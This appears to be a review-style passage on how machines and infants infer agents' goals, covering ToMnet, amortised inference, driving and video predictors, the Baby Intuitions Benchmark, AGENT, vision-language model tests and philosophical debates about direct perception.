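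With more complex agents, ToMnet needed a vector of eight numbers for each agent, and Rabinowitz and colleagues could find little structure in these vectors until they added a penalty on how much information the vectors carried. The agent's type and its favourite object then occupied separate dimensions. The vectors also split one type into two groups that nobody had known about, agents that followed walls clockwise and agents that followed them anticlockwise. The researchers could feed each group's average vector into the prediction network to compare how the two groups would move. ToMnet therefore represents the *agent* explicitly, in a form that people can change and reuse, but the goal is mixed in with other traits.

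The test of ToMnet is also much closer to a genuine false-belief test. The agents had memory and could see only a 5-by-5 window, while ToMnet saw the entire maze. An agent would see its favourite object, walk away to reach a compulsory stop, and then go back. Sometimes the objects swapped places as it reached the stop. If the agent could see the swap, it usually didn't return to the old place, but if the swap happened out of view, it went back as if nothing had changed. ToMnet predicted this pattern, though its predictions changed less sharply at the limit of the agent's sight than the agent's behaviour did.

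More surprisingly, a ToMnet trained without any swaps made much the same predictions. Chen's observer had failed when its training data left out the hidden scenes. The difference is probably that the ToMnet's data contained plenty of other evidence about limited sight. They showed entire mazes, in which agents wandered past objects just outside their field of view. Training data need not include the exact event a predictor is later tested on, but they do need to include cases where the competing explanations predict different behaviour.

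Recent systems have developed the idea in opposite directions. *ToM2Vec* (2026) represents a partner with continuous vectors and coordinates better than its baselines in five settings, including with partners absent from its training, but training it requires a partner's written reasoning. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) instead trains its network on labelled intentions, such as picking up an onion in a cooking game. The labels make its output easy to read, but the designer must again list the possible intentions in advance.

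### Training a fast network on a slow model's answers

Rabinowitz and colleagues describe ToMnet as *amortising* its inference. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) defines this as using solutions to earlier inference problems, or other computation done in advance, to solve later ones faster. An ordinary inverse planner starts from scratch with each new agent, whereas an amortised one does most of the computation during training and then needs only a single quick pass through a network for each new case.

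To build one for the kitchen, a programmer would draw a goal at random, tea or coffee, put the jars in random places, and let the Boltzmann-rational planner walk to the shelf. After many thousands of simulated mornings, the programmer trains a network $q$ to name the goal from the steps and the positions of the jars, by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{g \sim P(g),\ \text{actions} \sim P(\cdot \mid g)}\big[\log q(g \mid \text{actions})\big]$$

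The network does best on this measure when $q$ equals the probability that Bayes' rule gives. With the numbers used earlier, tea was the goal on 98 percent of the simulated mornings that began with two steps towards the tea, so the network should learn to output 0.98 without running a planner.

Psychologists already fit models of the mind in this way. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes the usual method, in which one network summarises simulated data and another turns the summary into probabilities for the model's hidden quantities. Researchers can also use a network for only the slowest part of the computation. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024), a network approximates the person's best decision, and the inferences are very close to those from exact formulas. *Probabilistic programs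 for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (2017) keeps the path planner and trains networks to guess which of the planner's internal choices are worth considering, so that inference can run in real time.

Amortisation makes explicit and direct methods harder to tell apart. The kitchen network is as direct as Chen's when it runs, but it outputs a goal and was trained using an explicit planner. ToMnet outputs behaviour, yet its predictions for the simplest agents match exact Bayesian inference. So even if we find no planner inside a network, its answers may still match a planner's.

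When the world changes, an explicit planner needs only a new map, while the amortised network must already have trained on similar maps. Simulation makes such training fairly easy, since a programmer can swap the jars as often as they like. But the network also inherits the planner's mistakes. If the simulated woman never walks half asleep to the wrong cupboard, the network won't learn to treat a real woman's coffee as an accident.

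### Direct prediction on roads, in kitchens and on phones

Chen's robot and ToMnet's grid worlds are now history as far as performance goes. Direct predictors have since moved to real people and enormous datasets, and self-driving cars provide the largest published example here. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models at the company Waymo on 447,000 hours of driving. From five seconds of movement, a road map and the state of the traffic lights, the models predict the next eleven seconds for eight road users together. They write the future as a series of small movements, much as a language model writes words:

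$$P(\text{future} \mid S) = \prod_{t} \prod_{m=1}^{8} P\big(a_t^m \mid \text{all earlier movements},\, S\big)$$

Here $S$ is the scene and $a_t^m$ is the movement of road user $m$ at step $t$. No term represents where anyone wants to go. The model draws one movement at a time, so each sample is a single definite future rather than the grey average that pixel error produces. However, the model relies on other software to find the cars and pedestrians and measure their speed, rather than starting from pixels.

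Training error fell as a power law in computing power, so each tenfold increase cut it by about the same fraction. Larger models also drove better in simulation, where their own errors could affect what happened next. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, the best language model would be about 50 times larger than the best driving model. They suspect that driving models need relatively more data because few unusual manoeuvres appear in it, which is the coverage problem at a much larger scale.

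Video models start from raw images, as Chen's did, but the best no longer rely on pixel error. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes VANE, which predicts how a fixed image-recognition network will encode the next frame. The encoding preserves what is in the scene but drops much of its surface detail. In a smaller version of the system, predicting these encodings instead of pixels raised action-recognition accuracy from 56.1 to 72.3 percent.

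The standard test of anticipation uses videos that people filmed with head-mounted cameras in their kitchens. Each clip stops one second before an action starts, and the system has to predict the action's verb and object. The score is how often the right pair is among the system's five guesses, averaged so that rare actions count as much as common ones.

| System | Parameters | Score on the validation set |
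| --- | --- | --- |
| PlausiVL (2024) | 8 billion | 27.6% |
| V-JEPA 2 (2025) | 1 billion | 39.7% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (2026) | 1 billion | 38.4% |
| VANE (2026) | 1 billion | 45.5% |

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that its general-purpose video features beat systems designed specifically for anticipation. Only a small add-on network learns the names of the actions. VANE's biggest gain was in naming the object, where it scored 67.6 percent against 56.2 percent for V-JEPA 2.1.

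Scores on the official test set are much lower. *JFAA* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) won that year's challenge with a small network on top of V-JEPA 2.1, and *TAP-JEPA* (Wang and Xu, 2026) came second with 27.91 percent, 0.04 points behind. So even these systems' five best guesses usually miss the next action. Predicting the next action also requires less than inferring a goal. One second before a woman opens a cupboard, her hand may already be moving towards it, so a correct guess of "open cupboard" doesn't show that the system has inferred that she wants tea.

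The closest modern counterpart to Chen's experiment is a model of a multiplayer video game. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) trained it only to predict future frames from past frames and actions. When the researchers withheld some players' actions, the model still recovered their decisions from the images. The paper describes this as emulating a theory of mind. But the players whose actions were recorded in the training data were bots that acted fast and consistently, so the model may have learned the bots' habits. The researchers found that the model stayed coherent when humans took the controls, which is encouraging but gives little evidence about whether it predicted what those humans were trying to do.

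Generating video from a stated goal is still difficult. *Ego2Act* (2026) gives video generators the opening scene and the outcome of an everyday task, and requires them to generate the steps in between. The best models have difficulty producing a believable execution. *MindWorldBench* (2026) makes the related criticism that video generators simulate the physical effects of actions but have no mechanism for modelling why people act.

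Phones give a predictor a longer view of one person's life. LongNAP, from Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, learned from a month of screenshots from each of 20 people. Given someone's last 16 actions, it predicts the next eight. A language model graded how well each prediction matched what the person did, from 0 to 1:

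| Method | Average grade |
| --- | --- |
| The same base model, trained directly to copy the actions | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, with examples from the person's past | 0.27 |
| LongNAP | 0.38 |

About 17 percent of LongNAP's predictions matched well (a grade of at least 0.5), and 26 percent of its most confident ones did. Its lead over Gemini shrank to 13 percent on people whose data it had not trained on.

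LongNAP isn't a pure direct predictor, because it writes notes about the person before predicting what they will do. The notes might record that the person puts off writing papers or prefers a certain messaging app, and LongNAP saves them for later. Training rewards only accurate predictions, but the notes describe the person in plain words that somebody can read and correct. LongNAP scored nearly twice as high as direct copying, which suggests the notes help. However, it also trains differently and can look up the past, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notes.

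### What vision-language models make of a hidden block

Researchers now give general-purpose vision-language models, which take images and text, a test much like Chen's without training them specifically for it. In the Director Task, a figure called the director sits across a table from the model, and a partition hides one block from the director. If the director asks for the largest block and that block is hidden, the director must mean the largest one the director can see.

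In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the task to nine models. On average, the models were right 71.3 percent of the time when listing what the director could see, but moved the right block only 12.0 percent of the time. Gemini 3.0 Pro got all 12 scenes right, while seven of the other eight got none right. All seven models that the researchers retested without the partition picked the right block every time, so they could see the blocks well enough.

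The later study by Guo and colleagues casts doubt on the apparent explanation, that the models failed to use what they knew about the director's view. In that study, most of the GPT models chose the hidden block in no more than 7 percent of replies when the prompt simply asked which block they would move. These included GPT-5.5, which had chosen the hidden block in 10 of Zhang's 12 scenes. This time it had time to reason before answering, and the prompt spelled out when the director could see a block.

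Six GPT models chose the hidden block more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points, when they were first asked which blocks the director could see. In Zhang's version, the same kind of question had raised the share of correct moves to 59.3 percent. Guo and colleagues think the question changes how a model interprets the request, so that "the largest block" comes to mean the largest one in its own view. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies even with the extra question. When the prompt stated that the director didn't know about the hidden block and was referring only to visible ones, fewer than 1 percent of replies correctly listed what the director could see but still chose the hidden block.

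## Whether predictors track goals or surface cues

A predictor that is right about the woman in the kitchen every morning may have learned that she likes tea, or only that she turns left. Psychologists have long had to distinguish between explanations like these when studying infants, who can't answer questions. In their usual method, *violation of expectation*, they show an infant the same kind of event several times, then show it two endings and time how long it looks at each. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, so a longer look at one ending suggests that they expected the other.

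Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned this method into a test that machines can take too. Its videos show a grid from above, in which a simple shape, the agent, moves around walls and objects. A model watches eight trials in which the agent behaves consistently, then a ninth with one of two endings. The model's surprise is its prediction error at the worst moment of the ninth trial:

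$$\text{surprise} = \max_t \lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is what happened at step $t$, either the agent's move or the next video frame, and $\hat{x}_t$ is the prediction. The model gets a pair right if its surprise is higher for the ending that the designers call unexpected, so guessing scores 50 percent. The unexpected ending usually looks more like the first eight trials than the expected one does, so a model that only compares pictures will tend to get the pair wrong.

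### Two objects swap places

BIB's preference task is almost the same as the kitchen swap. Eight times, the agent starts from the same square and goes to the same one of two objects, which stay in roughly the same places. Then the objects trade places. The agent takes a new route to its usual object in the expected ending, and its old route to the other object in the unexpected one. The task comes from a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, in which infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball rather than a bear. After the swap, they looked longer when the hand went to the old place and took the bear.

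The eight trials can't settle whether the agent prefers the object or the place, but the practice data could. Gandhi and colleagues provided 28,000 practice episodes, all with expected endings. In 10,000 of them, two objects were right beside the agent in changing positions, and the agent kept choosing the same one. In another 10,000, an agent crossed the grid to reach a single object. A model had to combine what it learned from both kinds of episode. Unlike Chen's successful observer, which was trained on the kind of scene it was later tested on, the model saw this evidence only in scenes that looked different from the test.

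Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks modelled on ToMnet, each of which compresses the eight trials into a vector and uses it to predict the ninth. Two learned by behaviour cloning to predict the agent's next move. BC-MLP processes each moment separately and averages the results, while BC-RNN is a recurrent network, which processes them in order. The third, Video-RNN, is also recurrent and predicts the next frame.

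| Task | The ending that should surprise the model more | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | The agent goes to the other object, in the old place | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
| Multi-agent | The familiar agent, not a new one, goes to the other object | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Inaccessible goal | The agent goes to the other object although it could reach its usual one | 76.9% | 81.6% | 74.0% |
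| Efficient path | The agent repeats a detour after the barrier has gone or moved | 94.0% | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| Inefficient agent | An agent that used to be efficient takes a detour, not one that always did | 73.8% | 56.5% | 50.1% |
| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key it doesn't need | 67.0% | 77.9% | 79.9% |

BC-MLP's 26.3 percent is the most informative score here because it is far below the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing. Reversing all of BC-MLP's answers would make it right on 73.7 percent of the pairs, so it must have learned something that separates the two endings. According to Gandhi and colleagues, the network learned where the agent goes instead of what it goes to. It could have scored this low without using that rule on every pair. If it followed the place on a fraction $q$ of the pairs and guessed on the rest, it would score $(1-q)/2$, and 26.3 percent corresponds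 to a $q$ of about 0.47.

A score near 50 percent is much harder to interpret. The model may have learned nothing, it may follow the object in half of the scenes and the place in the other half, or it may use a rule unrelated to either. Gandhi and colleagues had to look at the predictions themselves to find that the two recurrent networks had predicted a move to the nearer object in about 70 percent of trials. If the preferred object is the nearer one in half of the test scenes, this rule scores 50 percent however consistently a model applies it.

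The high scores on efficient paths show that the networks weren't just matching pictures, because the unexpected ending there repeats a path the network has already seen. But agents in general take short routes, and a network can learn this from the practice episodes without remembering anything about the particular agent. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, explain the better-than-chance results on inaccessible goals in a similar way. A network that has learned only that agents go to objects and that walls block them will make a smaller error when just one object is within reach. On instrumental actions, the networks predicted that the agent would go straight to its object, which scores almost perfectly when there is no barrier and near chance when a barrier blocks the object.

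The networks mostly failed when the answer depended on what a particular agent had done before, with one partial exception, BC-MLP's 73.8 percent on inefficient agents. For value learning this is the worst place to fail, because an assistant needs to know what the person it is helping wants, and learning that people generally take the shortest way to a shelf doesn't help much with that.

### Eleven-month-olds watch the same videos

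Stojnić and colleagues showed BIB's videos to 11-month-old infants over Zoom, 26 of them in a first experiment and 58 in a second. In both experiments, the infants looked longer when the agent went to the other object after the swap, and when it took a needlessly long path after the walls had changed. The result for the swap was only just statistically significant each time (p = 0.040 and p = 0.049), though appearing in both experiments makes it more credible. The three networks' predictions matched the infants' expectations about paths but not about objects.

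On the other four tasks, the infants showed no clear expectation. In the multi-agent task, they looked slightly longer at the *expected* ending, perhaps because it was the only one in which a new shape appeared. In the inaccessible-goal task, the walls had moved, and the infants may have taken the scene for a different place where the agent's earlier choices no longer applied. The key was a tool they had never handled.

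By BIB's standard, infants fail most of the test. Its designers took the "right" answers from earlier experiments and from reasoning about agents, so a model with a perfect score would not be behaving like the infants in this study. Stojnić and colleagues also compared the whole pattern of surprise across the six tasks. A hypothetical observer that always finds both endings equally surprising came closer to the infants, with an error of 0.143, than any of the networks, whose errors ranged from 0.297 to 0.492. This is partly because the infants barely distinguished the endings on four tasks, so the swap is better evidence of a real difference between infants and networks.

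Stojnić and colleagues go too far when they conclude that infants expect efficient behaviour even from an agent that has always wandered needlessly. The infants' looking times for such an agent did not differ significantly between the endings, nor did they differ significantly from the pattern for an efficient agent. Neither result establishes that the infants expected anything.

### Counting objects instead of places

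*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) applies inverse planning to BIB. Its model, HBToM, scored 99.7 percent on the preference task. HBToM gives each agent two hidden properties: the probability that it will choose each object, and a parameter β for how reliably it takes the best route. The model updates its estimates of both over the eight trials, using a Boltzmann-rational planner.

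Once the model has worked out which object each trip was for, the preference part is little more than counting. If the prior gives each of two objects a weight of $\alpha$, and $n_A$ of the agent's $n$ trips were to object A, then

$$P(\text{next goal is A}) = \frac{n_A + \alpha}{n + 2\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the probability is 0.9 after eight trips out of eight and 0.5 for an agent not seen before. ToMnet approximated nearly the same formula for agents that moved at random, but there it counted moves. After the swap, a tally of "blue 8, red 0" still predicts correctly, but an equally simple tally of "left 8, right 0" does not. Much of HBToM's success on this task therefore comes from the decision to count objects, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made in advance.

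Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also built into HBToM the penalty for each step, the effects of keys and locks, and the assumption that an agent won't set out for an object it can't reach. Its input is a symbolic description of the grid instead of the video, although a variant that extracted the symbols from 3D images did about as well. Its own measure of surprise combines changes in the goal probabilities, in β and in how well the model explains the scene. They tuned the weights of this measure on artificial episodes.

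The result shows that inverse planning handles the swap easily when it has the built-in assumption that goals are objects, but it doesn't show how a system could learn that assumption. If an agent preferred a place, such as a sunny corner, HBToM could not represent this preference and would predict that the agent would follow the object that used to be there.

### Better networks and their remaining errors

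Direct predictors can learn to follow the object from this data, so the earlier failures were due to the particular networks used in 2021. Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, trained a transformer, the type of network used in large language models, on the same practice episodes. It has about 770,000 parameters, fewer than either behaviour-cloning network, and receives only the video. It keeps the three small patches that changed most in each frame and predicts the agent's next position and the next frame. It scored 80.8 percent on the preference task, with no planner and no list of goals.

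Hein and Diepold also looked at what the transformer relied on. Showing it one trial instead of eight barely changed its score. When they removed patches one at a time, the most influential one came from the last two frames of the trial in 52.6 percent of cases, around when the agent reaches its object. The network may have learned a rule like "the agent ends up beside whatever it ended up beside last time", which is enough to predict what the woman does when the tea moves.

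Some of the network's other scores are misleading. On inefficient agents it scored 34.1 percent, well below chance, but Hein and Diepold don't think it had learned a false rule about them. The training data contained no inefficient agents, so the network probably made larger errors on anything such an agent did. Finding the cause of a score this low takes further work.

The network's 84.7 percent score on instrumental actions overstates its understanding, because it had learned when events happen in these videos but not what causes them. In the practice episodes, the key was always right next to the agent, and the barrier had always vanished by the time the agent reached its goal. In the test, the network usually predicted that the key would disappear at the first step, even when it was far from the agent. It also often predicted that the barrier would disappear near the end, although nobody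 had used the key.

Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023), in *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, used a network called IRENE. It receives the type, position, colour and shape of everything in each frame, along with how the items are arranged, instead of pixels. A graph network processes each frame by passing information between related items, and a transformer summarises the eight trials. The table compares these models with the best of the three 2021 networks on each task. Bortoletto and colleagues left HBToM out of their comparison because of its strong assumptions and tailored measure of surprise, so its column is not strictly comparable with the others.

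| Task | Best 2021 network | Video transformer | IRENE | HBToM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | 48.3% | 80.8% | 48.5% | 99.7% |
| Multi-agent | 50.3% | 49.2% | 74.9% | 99.2% |
| Inaccessible goal | 81.6% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 99.7% |
| Efficient path | 99.2% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 94.9% |
| Inefficient agent | 73.8% | 34.1% | 85.7% | 96.6% |
| Instrumental action | 79.9% | 84.7% | 71.5% | 98.5% |

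None of the networks does well on both of the first two tasks. The transformer follows the object but doesn't distinguish one agent from another, and it sometimes drew the familiar agent in its predicted frame instead of the new one. IRENE distinguishes the agents but doesn't follow the object. Bortoletto and colleagues tried 14 other combinations of the practice tasks, and none changed IRENE's preference score by more than two points.

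They conclude from the multi-agent score that IRENE attaches preferences to particular agents. That is hard to reconcile with a preference score no better than guessing. Perhaps IRENE tracks objects only when their positions vary from trial to trial, as they do in the multi-agent task, and makes no consistent prediction when object and place conflict. But one of their variants suggests another explanation. When the network received only the directions between neighbouring items, it scored 98.2 percent on the multi-agent task, 49.8 percent on preference and 31.7 percent on efficient paths. A network that can't predict an efficient path to an object probably hasn't learned which agent prefers which object. It may be responding to some other difference between a familiar agent and a new one.

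A successor to BIB, *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024), makes such shortcuts harder. It added eight tasks, two of which repeat the swap but vary how the shape starts moving. In one, the shape moves towards an object by itself. In the other, it moves only when a spinner knocks it. After the swap, the first shape should follow its object, while the second should end up in the old place, because a shape that moves only when knocked has no preferences. A model that always follows the object fails one of these two tasks. Li and colleagues' own transformer clearly beat the 2021 networks on BIB's preference task but did poorly on the new tasks.

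### Avoiding the obstacle

A second benchmark, *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), showed a network using a different cue. It contains 8,400 3D animations of agents that jump over walls, climb ramps and cross gaps to reach objects. The paper compared ToMnet-G, a version of ToMnet with a graph network, with BIPaCK, which combines inverse planning with a physics simulator. Both received the exact position of everything in the scene. People rated the same kinds of video, and an individual rater ranked the endings correctly 91 percent of the time.

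| What the training data left out | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 90% | 96% |
| The type of trial used in the test | 65% | 94% |
| The whole scenario used in the test | 71% | 94% |

With full training, ToMnet-G matched human performance overall and scored 84 percent on questions of preference. On the preference trials where a harder obstacle stood in front of the object the agent liked less, the network was right every time. When both objects were equally easy to reach, it scored 57 and 67 percent on the two versions of the task. Shu and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to predict that agents move away from difficult obstacles, which gives the right answer in the first case without inferring what the agent likes.

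ToMnet-G's worst score is 5 percent, even further below chance than BC-MLP's. It came from a type of trial left out of training, in which the unexpected ending showed the agent going straight through a solid wall. The network's error was smaller for the impossible path in 19 pairs out of 20. The other trials on efficiency had mostly rewarded predicting a straighter path, so the network had probably learned to predict straighter paths without learning anything about walls.

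One of AGENT's scenarios tests for something close to the ranking that value learning needs. The agent crosses an obstacle of medium difficulty to reach object A but gives up when the obstacle is very hard. For object B, it crosses only an easy one. The observer first sees A and B together in the test, where it must predict that the agent will choose A. ToMnet-G scored 89 percent after full training and 48 percent on types of trial it hadn't trained on. BIPaCK stayed at 94 percent or more because it estimates how much effort each object is worth to the agent and compares the two.

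BIPaCK has the usual advantages of an inverse planner, because its designers supplied the physics and the assumption that agents want objects. It made errors when it misestimated the effort an action required, for example by predicting that the agent would walk around a wall that it jumped over. AGENT also provides little evidence about newer networks. Bortoletto and colleagues reported in 2023 that no other paper had published AGENT scores, and that they had tried to rebuild the method from its description but failed.

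### Giving a network the goal

In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) measured how much a network benefits from having the goal as a separate input. Their scenes showed a character with two objects, one of which was always that character's favourite. One network received the goal as part of the character's description, as in "girl with goal cake". An otherwise identical network had to infer the goal from repeated examples. The first network reached perfect accuracy after about 20 passes through the data, while the second levelled off at about 82 percent.

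The networks differed more when the researchers introduced new characters with new goals. The network with the goal label predicted correctly almost immediately. The other dropped to chance, though it learned faster than it had the first time. This shows how useful a separate goal variable can be when the goals are new, but not that the first network could *infer* a goal, since the label nearly provided the answer.

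More data can make up part of the difference. In another of their experiments, the networks had to tell living characters from inanimate things by whether each moved on its own. A network trained directly on the final prediction improved from about 60 to 85 percent as its training set grew. A network that first learned the distinction as a separate step was nearly perfect with the smallest training set.

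### Vision-language models on the swap

Treger and Ullman also gave a version of the swap to eight general-purpose vision-language models and to 200 adults. A girl, a dog or another living character goes to one of two objects. The screen turns grey, the objects reappear in each other's places, and the observer chooses between two pictures of what happens next. In a second condition, a pendulum knocks a ball or another inanimate thing towards one of the objects. The accepted answer is that a living character goes to the same object in its new place, while an inanimate thing goes to the same place as before.

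Accuracy on living characters alone is misleading, because a model that always follows the object would score 100 percent. The table therefore converts the scores into how often each observer chose the picture with the *same object*. A good observer should choose that picture often for living characters and rarely for balls.

| Observer | Same object, living character | Same object, inanimate thing | Difference |
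| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 75% | 19% | 56 points |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% | 73 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% | 53 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% | 42 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% | 31 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 points |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% | −3 points |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% | −5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% | −12 points |

Four of the models, including the older one from three of the four families, make about the same predictions for girls as for balls. They can tell the two apart, since the eight models identified living characters correctly 98 percent of the time on average, but the distinction doesn't affect their predictions. Qwen 3.5 Plus's predictions differ more between girls and balls than the adults' do. Claude Opus 4.6 makes a milder version of the location error. It usually predicts that the girl will return to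 the old place, but it predicts a move to the object six times as often for a living character as for a ball.

All eight models now have successors, so Qwen's result is best treated as a minimum for what such systems can do. The task is also easier than BIB in some ways, because the pictures are familiar and there are no walls to get around. But the observer sees the girl make only one trip, which is weak evidence of a preference, and a quarter of the adults expected her to go back to the same place, so a model that makes the same prediction can't be ruled wrong from the video.

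## How people see goals in movement

People are the best evidence that an observer can infer goals quickly from very little data. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a film of moving geometric shapes, and viewers readily saw it as a story about characters. If people do this by recognising patterns of movement, direct predictors look much more promising. But people may instead be comparing possible goals, even when the judgement feels instant, and researchers disagree about which explanation is right.

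### Goals without minds

György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed infants a small circle that repeatedly jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle, then took the rectangle away. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it took a new, straight path. Csibra and Gergely (1998) argue in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* that the infants had related the action to its outcome and to the physical constraints of the scene. By their *principle of rational action*, an outcome explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach it under those constraints. Jumping no longer met this condition once the rectangle was gone, because the small circle could go straight to the large one.

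They call this way of interpreting behaviour the *teleological stance*. It explains an action by its outcome ("the chicken crossed the road to get to the other side") rather than by a mental state ("the chicken wanted to be on the other side"). An infant could use the first kind of explanation without any idea that chickens have minds, but would still have to represent an outcome that hasn't happened yet and check the action against it. So the theory requires explicit goal representations, and gives no support to the idea that infants predict behaviour without them.

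The teleological stance fails when the agent is wrong about the world, as when the woman goes to the closed left-hand cupboard where the tea used to be. Csibra and Gergely suggest that children handle such cases by attributing to the agent a fictional world in which the action is justified. This amounts to attributing a belief, and it gives the observer a new way to intervene. Someone limited to the teleological stance can only change the physical situation, for instance by blocking the left cupboard, but someone who attributes beliefs can tell the woman that the tea has moved.

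Csibra and Gergely conceded that the infants in their experiments may have attributed desires to the circle. They proposed giving the jumping-circle test to autistic children, which nobody had yet done. Autistic children have specific difficulty with tasks about mental states, but they should still pass this test if the teleological stance is a separate ability.

Other experiments support the emphasis on efficiency. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* reviews one in which infants of six to eight months looked longer at someone needlessly moving objects aside than at a reach that snaked around an obstacle in a way no real arm could. They apparently expect efficiency before they know much about what bodies can do. Liu (2017) concluded that ten-month-olds infer how much an agent values a goal from the effort it makes to reach it. AGENT's hardest preference scenario required the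 same inference.

The expectation that goals are *objects* seems less basic. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, found that three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things, can learn that a reach is aimed at an object or that it is aimed at a place. They don't start out expecting one rather than the other, so they could take a reach to mean "she wants the tea" or "she wants the left shelf." The assumption that goals are objects is built into HBToM, but infants may have to learn it.

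It is unclear whether infants are born expecting efficiency or learn to expect it from watching many efficient actions, as the networks tested on the infant benchmark probably did. According to *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants*, four-month-olds react to irrational actions only when a barrier is present, while six-month-olds react without one.

### Fast guesses and slower checks

*'Obsessed with goals'* (Csibra and Gergely, 2007) compares the teleological stance with two other mechanisms for inferring goals. An observer could associate actions with the effects they usually have, or could simulate the agent by asking "what would I want if I did that?" Many goals fit any action, so each mechanism needs an assumption to narrow them down. When using association, the observer assumes that an action is meant to produce whatever it produced before. Simulation requires assuming that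 the agent resembles the observer, and teleological reasoning requires assuming that the agent is efficient.

The assumptions fail in different circumstances. Running reliably makes people sweat, so an observer relying on association alone can't tell whether someone running towards a bus stop wants to catch the bus or to sweat. Simulation is little use when the agent's body is very different from the observer's. Teleological reasoning goes wrong when the observer doesn't know the constraints on the agent. Csibra and Gergely think people may use all three, with association quickly supplying a guess and the slower mechanisms checking it.

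They give teleological reasoning a special role in discovering new goals. Suppose a friend pours hot coffee from one cup to another, washes the empty cup in cold water, pours the coffee back, and repeats this several times. It looks pointless until the onlooker notices that the coffee is now cool enough to drink. The onlooker can infer the goal "cool the coffee without diluting it" without having it on a list beforehand, but only by knowing that a cup rinsed in cold water absorbs heat. The method therefore replaces a list of goals with a good deal of knowledge about how the world works.

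### What "direct" means to philosophers

Some philosophers deny that people usually need to work out other people's goals. Gallagher (2008), in *Direct perception in the intersubjective context*, argues that we directly perceive other people's intentions and feelings. He opposes *theory theory*, which says that people understand each other by applying something like a scientific theory of minds, and *simulation theory*, which says that they imagine themselves in the other person's place. He thinks perception is already "smart". When he looks at his car, he sees a car, not a red mass that he then identifies as one. In the same way, people see somebody reaching for a cake, rather than seeing an arm move and then inferring what the movement is for.

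Lavelle (2012), in *Theory-Theory and the Direct Perception of Mental States*, replies that theory theorists can accept all of this. Their theory concerns the unconscious processing that makes the conscious experience possible, and they don't claim that people consciously see bare movements and then add an inference. Gallagher grants that this processing may be complex. Some defenders of direct perception go further and claim that the unconscious processing isn't theory-like either. They point to mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. Lavelle argues that the evidence doesn't support this stronger claim.

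Her distinction also separates direct perception, which is a claim about the observer's experience, from direct prediction, which describes how a model is built. The experience of simply seeing a woman reach for the tea could come from an unconscious planner, an amortised network trained on a planner's answers, or a memory of past reaches, and how immediate it feels is not evidence for any of these.

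In *Direct Social Perception*, Krueger defends the bolder view that some mental states consist partly of visible behaviour. On this view, when we see someone's slumped shoulders, we see part of their sadness. He cites people with Moebius syndrome, whose faces are paralysed from birth. Many of them describe a muted emotional life, and he cites similar effects in people who have had Botox injections. This evidence is suggestive, but facial movements could strengthen an emotion through feedback without being part of it.

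Even if Krueger is right, many of the wants that matter for value learning have no visible part. A friend who opens the fridge and reaches for a bottle may be showing a desire for beer, but an observer can't see in the woman's walk to the shelf whether she prefers green tea to cocoa. The philosopher Shannon Spaulding argues that people can directly perceive only the intentions that guide movements and the emotions a person is having at the time, and that the direct perception thesis is therefore banal. Osler answers that Spaulding hasn't established this limit, and that the thesis wouldn't be banal even if she had.

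### Whether animals read minds or behaviour

Animal researchers have argued since the 1970s about how to tell whether an observer understands minds or only behaviour. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff showed a chimpanzee videos of a human actor and concluded that it recognised what the actor intended. Baggs (2020) recounts in *Book Review* that the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that the chimpanzee might have been using learned associations. Dennett proposed testing whether it understood false beliefs, an idea that led to the false-belief tests described earlier.

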